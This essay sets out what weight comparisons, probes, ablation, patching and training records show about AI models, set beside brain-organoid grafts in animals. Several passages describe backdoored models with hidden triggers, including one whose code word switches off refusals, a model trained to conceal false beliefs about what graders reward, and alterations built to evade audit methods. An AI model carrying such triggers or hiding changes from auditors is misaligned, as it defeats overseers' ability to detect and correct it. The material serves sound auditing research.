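In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to mention whales whenever a prompt contained a certain code. The model did so on 94 per cent of prompts with the code and 0 per cent of those without it, so an auditor without the code would have noticed nothing unusual. But when the group compared the model's weights with the original model's and translated the largest changes into words, "whale" ranked first, ahead of "the" and "for".

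Internal measurements can therefore find changes that behaviour tests miss, but they support claims of very different strength. Tissue or information can be present without being active, active without affecting anything, or able to affect behaviour without being enough to produce it. The table pairs each claim with a method for brains and one for models.

| Claim | Method for a brain | Method for a model |
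|---|---|---|
| It is present | Tracing connections | Comparing weights |
| It is active | Recording | Probes |
| The system uses it | Silencing | Ablation |
| It is enough to produce the behaviour | Stimulation | Activation patching |

### Present and active

Neuroscientists often trace connections between neurons with a modified rabies virus. The virus starts in chosen neurons, such as those of a graft, spreads backwards to the neurons that send them signals, and makes those neurons glow under a microscope. This shows which neurons are connected, but a connection that hardly ever carries a signal can look the same as one that often does.

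A model's wiring is its weights, and comparing two models starts with subtraction. For each block of weights they examined, Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the original model's values from the altered model's and split the result into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part links a pattern of activity, v, to a direction, u. When the pattern occurs, the change pushes the model's internal state in that direction. The number σ measures the strength of this link, and the strongest parts come first. The group then estimated which words each of the top directions would make more likely. In 11 of 12 test cases, the best version of the method put a word for the hidden behaviour among its first ten. The researchers knew which words to look for, but a real auditor would have only the lists, so they describe this score as a way to compare methods.

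Recordings show whether tissue is active. The National Eye Institute's *Human brain organoids implanted into mouse cortex respond to visual stimuli* (2022) describes how a team led by Duygu Kuzum laid transparent electrodes over human grafts in mice, so they could record from the tissue while viewing it through a microscope. When the mice saw a visual stimulus, the grafts responded in the same way as the surrounding mouse tissue.

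The type of electrode heavily affects what a recording picks up. Xing, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, cite a comparison on organoids in which electrodes wrapped around the tissue detected 7,785 nerve impulses, while flat ones detected only 2,025. Even wrapped electrodes mostly miss neurons deep inside the tissue.

Recording from a model is easy, because every number in it is available. The difficulty is knowing what the numbers mean, and researchers often use a probe to find out. Suppose they want to know whether a model registers that a statement is true. They run it on many true and false statements, save its activity h (a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers) each time, and train a small classifier on these lists. The simplest kind calculates

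w·h + b

and answers "true" if the result is positive. Training sets w and b. If the probe is usually right about new statements, the model's activity contains information that goes with truth.

### Used, and enough

The direct way to find out whether an animal uses a piece of tissue is to switch it off while the animal does a task. In a model, researchers can delete part of the activity, which they call ablation. If w has length 1, then

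h′ = h − (w·h)w

removes what the simple probe reads and leaves the rest of the activity alone.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information such as parts of speech from BERT and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a kind of information and how much removing it worsened the predictions.

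A probe's weights do not reliably show which features affect a model's behaviour either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment that split a probe for truth into simpler features. Ablating features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6 per cent of the time. Ablating the features that best matched the probe's weights changed it only about a third as often.

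Deleting any part of a model may disrupt it, so a good experiment also deletes an irrelevant part of similar size for comparison. A deletion can also make a part that matters look unimportant, if another part of the system takes over its function.

To show that some activity is enough to produce a behaviour, experimenters have to produce that activity themselves. They used light to do this in the Stanford rats' grafts, where the stimulation came to guide licking, and in the amnesic mice, where it brought back a memory. In a model, researchers can use activation patching. They run the model on two inputs, such as a picture of three objects and a picture of five, save the activity at some point in the first run, and paste it in at the same point in the second. They then check whether the answer changes from five to three.

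*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a 2025 study of image models that count, found that probes and patching can give conflicting results. In the middle layers, patching the activity at the positions of the objects in the picture changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from this activity, but patching it no longer changed the answer.

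A probe that scores perfectly at every layer also cannot show where changing the activity would have the largest effect. In the model Chameleon-7B, a probe could tell two tasks apart perfectly at every layer, partly because the tasks used different words. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that changing the activity had its largest effect at one early layer.

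Activity inside a system can be enough to produce a behaviour only when the rest of the system is in place. Activity pasted into a model changes its count only because later layers can turn that activity into an answer, and the rats' grafts guided licking only after the rats had been trained.

### What fine-tuning leaves in a model's activity

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's internal activity even while it processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty were trained on false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six were trained on bad advice, and six were trained to play a game in which they hid a word. The last was trained only on lists of numbers, from which it acquired a preference for cats.

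The group ran each model and its original on the same 10,000 pieces of random web text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in the middle layer:

δ = average of (h_new − h_old).

They translated δ into the words most closely associated with it. For the model trained on numbers, these included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". They also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answered ordinary requests, a technique called steering. When they steered the model trained on numbers and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about coffee for cat lovers.

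To measure how informative the words and steered answers were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. Other agents received only ordinary answers to the same requests. Some agents could also question the original and fine-tuned models. A separate model graded each description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the agent had the broad subject right.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
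|---|---|---|
| Activity comparison, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activity comparison, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The group then tested whether the models used δ. They took three models trained on false facts and replaced the part of their activity along δ with the original model's:

h′ = P h_old + (I − P) h_new, where P = δδᵀ ÷ ‖δ‖².

P picks out the part along δ, and I − P picks out the rest. After the replacement, all three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. One would expect this if fine-tuning had given the models a constant bias towards one subject, which improves their predictions on that subject and worsens them on others.

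Such a lean may be a product of artificial training. If every text in the data is about cakes, a model can improve by leaning towards cakes all the time, whereas a company's training data usually cover many subjects. Minder and colleagues raise this objection themselves and provide good evidence for it. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning texts greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2. Fine-tuning of the broad kind that produces chatbots left few traces or none. The 91 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often an auditor could work out what a commercial model's last round of training changed. (Mixing in web text also made the models learn the false facts less well, particularly one Llama model, so there was sometimes less to find.)

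A later method works better on mixed data. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the scores that the two models give to every possible next token on random web text, and count which tokens' scores rise most often. This requires only the scores behind the model's outputs, not access to its internals. It outperformed the activity comparison at every mixture they tried, up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data.

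Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a model that had 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems reward and had been further trained to hide them. The tokens that rose most often included "chocolate", which matches a belief that graders like chocolate in recipes, and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another belief. By their count, tokens on the list related to at least a third of the beliefs. Some of the matches may be luck, since common words such as "math" and "population" could easily fit at least one of 52 beliefs.

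Even a clear trace may reflect the subject of the training data rather than the behaviour an auditor is worried about. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a code word was present. Comparing its weights with the original model's turned up refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". They also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the code word, but with a refusal every time. In one version of the experiment, the same comparison ranked those words just as high for the control. The comparison detected training about refusals, which both models had received, but could not show that only one of them had a code word that switched refusal off.

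*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on models' internal workings, describes another way to identify what fine-tuning added. Researchers first build a dictionary of the features in the original model's activity. They then update it using the original model on the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model on the original data, and finally the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the last combination probably come from the fine-tuning.

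### When the probe does the work

A probe learns from examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these invented labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label.

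| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the neural network did almost as well on random labels, so its 97.3 per cent is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random labels its selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

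Other researchers objected that the control task is rather unlike language. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while in the control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible probe for such a task would only memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative, which measures the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the model's activity. Memorised labels make the message longer, so this measure takes account of the effort needed to extract the labels as well as the probe's accuracy.

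Many current probes are built without training a classifier, but they have a similar weakness. To measure whether a model registers that it is being tested, researchers take its average activity on prompts that announce a test and subtract its average activity on prompts that resemble ordinary use. The difference is a direction, and the model is scored on how well this direction separates new prompts of the two kinds.

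Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tried 36 combinations of wording around identical tasks. The scores of four Qwen models rose with model size under one combination (correlation +0.94) and fell under another (−0.82). Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in scores. Directions that carried no information about testing reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the two kinds of prompt also differed in superficial ways.

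Noël compared models of different sizes. The problem may be smaller when comparing one model before and after fine-tuning, but anyone who reports that fine-tuning raised or lowered such a score should still show that the result holds with many wordings.

### Joining two models

Researchers can also compare two models by connecting the first layers of one to the last layers of the other, freezing both, and training only a simple layer between them. If the hybrid does as well as the second model, they often conclude that the two models encode similar information. A developer could use the same reasoning to argue that a fine-tuned model still represents things as the original did.

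In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show that this conclusion does not follow. They trained one model to sort plain patches of colour and another to recognise handwritten digits in grey. Then they joined the front of the colour model to the back of the digit model and trained the connecting layer to map each colour to a different digit. The hybrid sorted the colours with 100 per cent accuracy wherever they made the join, although neither model had been trained on the feature the other used. In a related experiment, they replaced the front model with ten clusters of random numbers, and the join still worked.

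This is probably because each model had sorted its inputs into ten well-separated clusters, so the connecting layer only had to match one set of clusters to the other. Some of the more unusual pairings are less impressive. A hybrid of an image model and a birdsong model classified ten kinds of picture with 88 per cent accuracy when the two were joined just before the last layer, so that it included hardly any of the birdsong model. When they were joined near the beginning, its accuracy was 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

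Failing to join two models proves little either, because a better connecting layer might have worked. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a version of the method that also accounts for which input changes do not affect each model. This version could distinguish models that relied on different cues, which the standard method could not.

### Patients who follow commands only in a scanner

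Neurologists use an internal test to look for awareness in patients who do not respond to anything at the bedside. They can find out how much the test misses by giving it to people whose abilities are already obvious. The review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the case that made the test famous. In 2006, Owen and others scanned the brain of a young woman in a vegetative state while asking her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through her apartment. Each request increased blood flow in particular regions of her brain, much as it did in healthy volunteers.

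Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, collected results from 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres. Staff tested at the bedside whether each patient responded to commands. They also gave commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" while a scanner or electrodes on the scalp recorded the patient's brain activity.

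| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Response in the brain recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None seen | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Seen | 112 | 43 (38%) |

A quarter of the patients who seemed unable to follow commands did follow them in the recordings. But the same recordings did not detect a response in 69 of the 112 patients (62 per cent) who visibly responded to commands.

Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons. The recorded tasks require minutes of sustained attention, much longer than a bedside command does, and many patients drift in and out of alertness. The centres also set strict thresholds to avoid false alarms. Even among healthy volunteers, the methods detected a response in 70 to 100 per cent, depending on the study. Results from the scanner and the electrodes agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

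The proportion of covertly responsive patients ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which used different tasks and recruited patients differently. The figure of 25 per cent is therefore not reliable for all unresponsive patients. The results for the missed patients are easier to interpret, because those patients could certainly follow commands.

A negative recording should change a doctor's mind only a little. Suppose a doctor thinks an unresponsive patient has a 50 per cent chance of being able to follow commands. If the recordings detect 38 per cent of patients who can, and give a false alarm for 5 per cent of those who cannot, then by Bayes' rule a negative result lowers that probability only to 39 per cent. The detection rate may differ between covertly aware and visibly responsive patients, and the false alarm rate is an assumption.

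### From an internal difference to a capacity

People argue from internal evidence in both directions. One argument is:

1. The altered system differs internally from the comparison system.
2. Systems that differ internally differ in what they can do.
3. So the alteration changed the system's capacities.

The first premise is nearly always true of grafts and fine-tuned models, but it does not establish much, because two rats from the same litter also have different brains.

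The second premise is false. Suppose part of a network calculates 2f(3x) + 5f(x), where f is the function that each of its two units applies. If an engineer swaps the units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the network calculates 5f(x) + 2f(3x). All four weights have changed, but the output is the same for every input. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that reordering units in this way can produce large differences throughout a comparison of weights. The same retraining would affect both versions equally, so they have the same capacities however much retraining is allowed. The two-weight networks described earlier also gave identical outputs, but one learned far faster than the other. Models with different weights and identical behaviour may therefore have the same capacities or different ones.

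A more defensible second premise is that the difference affects something the system uses to do X, or could use within the stated conditions and budget, and that the effect is large enough to change whether it succeeds. Ablation and patching can support the first part, but the second requires testing the system on X. The traces Minder and colleagues found affected what the models wrote, but a model that now keeps bringing up cats could presumably write about them before it was modified.

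The opposite argument has an extra premise:

1. Researchers found no internal difference.
2. If there had been one, they would have found it.
3. Capacities cannot change unless something inside the system changes.
4. So the alteration did not change the system's capacities.

The third premise is reasonable as long as both systems face the same conditions and have the same budget. Two copies of a model with identical weights, running on the same software, have the same capacities, and an engineer can easily check that the weights are identical by comparing the files. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so "no internal difference" can then only mean no difference in some summary, such as a probe's score or the average activity on some texts, and the argument depends on the second premise.

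Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) rely on this kind of argument in their study of unlearning, *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*. They made models forget a subject in many languages by changing only one middle layer. They checked the result with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to the activity in earlier layers, skipping the layers in between. They took the outcome as confirmation of "genuine knowledge removal".

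The check is evidence against one kind of suppression. If only the last few layers were blocking an answer, the lens should still have detected that answer in the layers just before them. But the lens relies on earlier layers storing information in the same form as the last layer, and Petrowitsch and colleagues explain why they may not. They also cite earlier work that found the lens unreliable in early layers and useless on some models, including BLOOM, one of the three models that Li and colleagues studied. Changing a middle layer might alter the form in which the model stores a fact without removing the fact.

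Li and colleagues could test the second premise much as Bodien and colleagues did, by using the lens on models known to have the knowledge but not show it, such as an unlearned model that recovers the knowledge after a little retraining on unrelated facts. If the lens found nothing in these models either, its failure to find the knowledge in Li and colleagues' own models would be weak evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

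The premise is harder to defend if someone may have tried to hide the change. Petrowitsch and colleagues made a version of the whale model that showed almost no trace of the change on ordinary text. Comparing output scores then failed to find the whales, though comparing weights still ranked them first. Other alterations defeated the weight comparison but not the methods that use ordinary text, and no single method worked against both kinds of alteration. A theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues implies that, for certain simple networks, the premise is false for every efficient method if their cryptographic assumption holds.

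## What the record of how a system was made adds

A language model trained only on text from before 1940 cannot have memorised that the World Health Organization began in 1948. We can know this from the record of its training alone, without questioning the model in eight languages or building a probe. The conclusion holds for every prompt, including those no tester would think of.

The model might still give the right year by guessing, or because someone tells it later, in a prompt or by fine-tuning. A model can also work out a fact that its developers left out. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a model fine-tuned only on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. Three such distances are usually enough to locate a city, and the model could say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it. Filtering the fine-tuning data for the word "Paris" would not have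 prevented this, because the word did not appear there.

The subject of the training data can also be a poor guide to what a model learns from it. One of the models that Minder and colleagues studied learned to prefer cats by training on lists of numbers. Records are also often wrong in their details. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on documents in English, but the model learned some basic French. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention short French phrases in otherwise English documents as the likely source.

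### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach a model about biological weapons.

A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter version of the filter removed everything flagged, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged for the final stage and restored the harmless ones.

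The group tested the models' knowledge with a public benchmark on biology relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on it, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that never shows a model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects had not fallen.

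The group then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on 24,453 relevant documents for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models still showed substantial resistance to this fine-tuning, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles is a better test of whether anything was left to recover, because the articles had little to do with biology. After this fine-tuning, the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change. Other models had learned the subject before going through circuit breaking, an unlearning method that redirects a model's internal activity on unwanted text, and they quickly regained their knowledge.

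The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. The group wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. This shows a capacity to read and apply a paper on the subject, which may be all that a malicious user needs. Under the working definition, it does not count as a capacity to recall the facts, because the abstract supplied the answer. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts this way, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract in the prompt.

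Stephen Casper, one of the paper's lead authors, overstated the result when he told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". A model that can read well has a basis for learning almost any subject, and the paper concedes that 300 million tokens is not very much. Someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run many thousands. The paper suggests that good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the benchmark and its document collections cost over $200,000 to make.

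Filtering also seems to remove knowledge more effectively than tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. If so, a record of what developers left out is good evidence about what a model knows but much weaker evidence about how it will behave.

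### How quickly a filtered model catches up

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered it out of training data, either by single tokens or by whole documents. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut in computation.

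A probe could still tell medical words from other words in the filtered models almost as well as in the unfiltered one. Recognising that a subject is medical evidently takes much less than knowing medicine, so success with such a probe would be poor evidence that medical knowledge had survived.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much text from medical papers a filtered model needs before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows the results for models with about a billion weights.

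| What the developers did | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Removed medical documents before training | 100,000 |
| The same, then applied representation misdirection | 150,000 |
| Removed medical tokens before training | 230,000 |
| Removed medical documents and trained against some of them | 2,090,000 |

A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, seems surprisingly few next to the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. But nobody could learn medicine from so little text. The model probably learned how medical papers are written, including their stock phrases and common terms, which is enough to improve its average predictions. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts, which a model is much less likely to learn this way. A filtered model that catches up quickly on a broad measure may therefore have had no hidden knowledge to recover.

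For the model in the last row of the table, Glarou and Jaggi took an extra step at every fiftieth step of training that made it worse at predicting medical documents. This model had processed medical text throughout its training, yet it needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning to catch up as the model that was simply trained without those documents. A record that a model processed some material therefore doesn't prove that it retained any of what was in it, so the record also has to include what the training did with the material. The result also shows that a model never trained on the material is not always the slowest to learn it.

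A record of filtering is also hard to interpret without an unfiltered model for comparison. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Other researchers then fine-tuned it on some of those genomes, which improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. But, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filtering. So the improvement doesn't show how much of the lost ability came back.

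All of this depends on the filter finding the harmful material. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), filtering fails when developers identify only half of the harmful examples. The paper discusses an alternative that directs what a model learns from known harmful examples into a separate set of weights, which developers can later delete. Some of what the model learns from unidentified examples on the same subject also ends up in those weights, so the method tolerates more mistakes than filtering does.

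### Exact and certified unlearning

Filtering doesn't help when a deletion request arrives after training. The surest response is to retrain from scratch without the data, the standard way to achieve exact unlearning. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that requires less retraining, in which the developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a network on each and combines their answers. If there are ten equal parts and someone withdraws a document, only the network that used it needs retraining, which takes about a tenth of the computation.

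A developer who knows which data caused a problem may still fail to remove its effects by using a shortcut such as machine unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tried to undo the effects of data that an attacker had planted in the training sets of image classifiers and language models. They specified which data to remove and allowed a fairly large computing budget, but the unlearning methods failed against several types of attack.

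Certified unlearning is a compromise that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let M be the model that an unlearning method produces and R a model retrained without the data. Both depend on chance, so each has a probability of landing in any given set of possible models, T. The method is certified, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such set

e^(−ε) × (Pr[R in T] − δ) ≤ Pr[M in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in T] + δ.

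The first parameter, ε, limits the ratio between the two probabilities. If ε is 0.1, unlearning can produce a given kind of model at most about 10.5 per cent more often than retraining does, plus a small allowance, δ. This allowance matters most for outcomes that retraining would hardly ever produce. If both parameters are zero, the two distributions are the same and the unlearning is exact.

Suppose 1 per cent of retrained models would correctly predict a patient's diagnosis. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent of unlearned models would do so. With ε = 5, there is effectively no upper limit, because e⁵ is about 148 and 148 times 1 per cent is more than 100 per cent.

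T can be any set of models, including the set that would relearn the diagnosis within a hundred steps. A strict certificate therefore covers capacities under any conditions and any retraining budget, which no finite list of tests can do. But some certificates cover only a particular output, such as accuracy on the forgotten data.

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) introduced the definition and a method for simple linear models. The method estimates how far the deleted example shifted the weights and reverses that shift. Random noise added during training hides the remaining error. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) describes a later extension to deep networks.

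### Slightly altered pictures

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, argue that even a certified model can give itself away when someone makes a tiny change to a forgotten picture. They compared the unlearned network m with a retrained network a on many slightly altered copies, x′, of a picture whose correct label is y:

r = Pr[m(x′) = y] ÷ Pr[a(x′) = y].

If r is above 1, the unlearned network recognises the altered copies more often than the retrained one does. Hsu and colleagues call this residual knowledge. On a standard set of small photographs, they found it for more than 7 per cent of the forgotten pictures, with changes too slight for a person to notice.

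They also give a theorem about disagreement between the two networks. A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. If a region covers half the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in that space, fewer than one in a million points on the sphere lie more than 0.1 away from the region. So if the two networks disagree on half of all possible inputs, most of which look like static, then almost every picture has a close neighbour on which they disagree. Hsu and colleagues call such disagreement "inevitable".

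But disagreement on altered pictures does not show that an unlearned network has retained knowledge, because two networks retrained from scratch with different random starting weights would also disagree on some of them, although neither had seen the originals. An exactly retrained network also meets the certificate's conditions for every ε and δ, because the conditions only limit how much a network may differ from a retrained one. A theorem that assumes only the certificate therefore cannot prove that an unlearned network has kept anything.

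The experiments are better evidence, because r measures which network does better on the forgotten pictures. Even then, r should be higher than is typical for two separately retrained networks. The theorem is still a useful warning that a certificate limits how often unlearning produces a network with some property. The one network a company releases may still not match a particular retrained network on every input.

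### The same weights from different data

A certificate describes a procedure, so anyone relying on it has to know that the developer followed the procedure. Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can check this by examining the finished model, because training with and without a given piece of data can lead to the same weights.

Developers usually train a network on small batches of examples. Each example suggests a change to the weights, called a gradient, and the network moves by the average:

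new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the batch),

where η is the learning rate. Suppose a batch contains Alice's photograph and one other, with gradients of 1 and 5 for some weight. The average is 3. Two other people's photographs with gradients of 2 and 4 also average 3, so they would change the weight by exactly the same amount.

A dishonest developer can exploit this. When Alice asks for her photograph to be removed from the training data, the developer leaves the model unchanged and edits the training log, replacing each batch that included the photograph with one that doesn't but gives nearly the same update. An auditor who repeats each step in the forged log will get the recorded weights, apart from the small errors that computers normally make.

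Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each step they replaced, they sampled many other batches and kept the closest match. With batches of 1,000 pictures, the error in the weights was about a millionth. It stayed below one ten-thousandth even when they drew the substitutes from a sixtieth of the data. They conclude that neither the final weights nor a log of this kind can prove deletion. A developer would need to let outsiders audit the procedure, perhaps with cryptographic methods that prove which data a computation used.

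One objection is that honest training would almost never choose those substitute batches. The strict definition of unlearning compares probabilities, so it is not enough that training could in principle have done without Alice's data. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could also adjust how often each batch comes up until the probabilities match. The rule for choosing batches would then depend on Alice's photograph, which hardly seems like deleting it. Their main point still holds, because a single set of weights does not show how likely training was to produce it.

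Models with identical weights have identical capacities, whatever data produced them, so the training record does not affect what a model can do. If a model can recite Alice's medical history, a forged log does not make it less able to. Nor would proof that her records helped to train it give it that ability if it could not recite her history within any realistic budget. The argument from identical weights is about the influence of data, which matters to Alice if she withdrew her consent or wants to be paid.

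The record of how a system was made is indirect evidence of its capacities. A regulator who accepts that a model cannot know about nerve agents because the developer filtered out information about them is trusting the developer's account of the data. The forged log also shows a gap in the argument from history. The developer chose the substitute batches because they imitated Alice's photograph, so information about it could reach a new model through the choice of other people's pictures. The record therefore needs to cover how the developer selected the data as well as what the data contained.

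### What the record of a graft leaves open

A laboratory can't retrain a rat from scratch, but it can document a transplant in detail. That record describes the starting conditions, but most of what matters for the animal's capacities develops afterwards.

| What the record fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Source of the cells | Which types of cell they became |
| Dose | How many survived and multiplied |
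| Site | Where their fibres grew |
| Age of the host at surgery | How the host's brain adapted |
| Time since the transplant | Which connections work |

All the Stanford rats received an organoid, but some had no graft two months later, and the surviving grafts kept growing, so an old test result may no longer describe a grafted animal. A model's weights, by contrast, stay the same until somebody changes them, so a test result for one copy still applies to an identical copy a year later.

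According to The Transmitter's *In vivo veritas*, an essay on transplanting human neurons into rodents, human cortical neurons take years to mature fully, while those of a mouse take a few weeks. Human neurons transplanted into a mouse's brain still mature largely at the human pace, and need 9 to 12 months to develop complex branches and strong, adaptable synapses.

The behaviour tests on the Stanford rats and the Nanjing mice therefore took place too early to show how an animal with a year-old graft would behave. Testing a thousand rats at 90 days, in a much harder maze, would not help, because the cells would still be too young. We need the record to know which stage of development a null result applies to, because the test scores don't show it.

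The date of surgery does not always establish how mature a graft is, because maturation also depends on the cells' genes. When researchers disabled two genes found only in humans, SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C, the transplanted neurons' synapses matured in 12 to 18 months instead of several years. Neurons with a damaged copy of another gene, SYNGAP1, which is associated with intellectual disability and autism, responded to visual stimuli months earlier than usual. A null result at six months with ordinary cells would therefore be weak evidence about a graft grown from the cells of a patient with a SYNGAP1 variant, even if both grafts used the same dose in the same place.

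Cells genetically altered to mature faster might let experimenters study later stages within a rodent's short life. But the altered genes could also affect how the neurons work, so the results might not apply to ordinary human tissue. Experimenters who instead wait and test older animals need comparison animals of the same age, because a two-year-old rat may do worse in a maze than a young one whether or not it has a graft.

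## Why capacities matter to ethics and what reviewers ask for

If a graft gave a mouse sharper hearing, it might do as well as other mice in a maze but still suffer in an ordinary laboratory, because noises they tolerate would distress it. Erler (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Transplantation*, uses a similar example to show how a new capacity can change what researchers owe an animal, even if it doesn't make the animal more like a person.

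The general argument is:

1. What we owe an animal depends at least partly on its capacities.
2. A graft of human brain tissue could change those capacities.
3. Normal behaviour on a few tests does not establish that they are unchanged.
4. So normal behaviour on a few tests does not settle what we owe an animal with a graft.

Philosophers who accept the first premise disagree about which capacities matter. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* contrasts Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer. Bentham thought the question to ask about animals was whether they can suffer. Singer agrees that pain matters equally whoever feels it, but thinks killing a chicken is less serious than killing a human being, partly because their capacities differ. A graft could therefore matter by making a mouse feel more pain, or by giving it abilities that make killing it a greater wrong.

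Some people reject the first premise. They object to mixing human and animal brains whatever the animal can do, because they think it offends human dignity or violates the animal's nature, so no behaviour test could resolve their objection. The National Academies committee treated such reactions as worth investigating but not decisive. Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals*, cite a survey in which about half of US citizens found it unacceptable to create animals with human brain cells by blastocyst complementation, the embryo method described earlier. In a small interview study about organoid transplants, most participants were in favour.

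### What a graft might change

*Transplantation of Human Brain Organoids* (Chen, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers should ask which of an animal's brain functions have improved instead of whether the animal has become "more human". Traits such as self-awareness may not be unique to humans. A gain in a single function is also likely to come much sooner than a human-like mind.

They rank the possible gains by moral importance, with movement and the senses at the bottom, abilities such as memory higher, and self-awareness at the top. The size of a gain also matters. They suggest that a 1 per cent improvement might be unimportant and a 20 per cent improvement important, though the threshold probably depends on the function.

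They expect limited gains because the organoid grafts of 2019 were small and stayed in one place. Such a graft might have a large effect on vision or movement, which depend on fairly local circuits. It could also join a circuit that already stores memories, but it would be much less likely to create an ability that depends on many regions working together.

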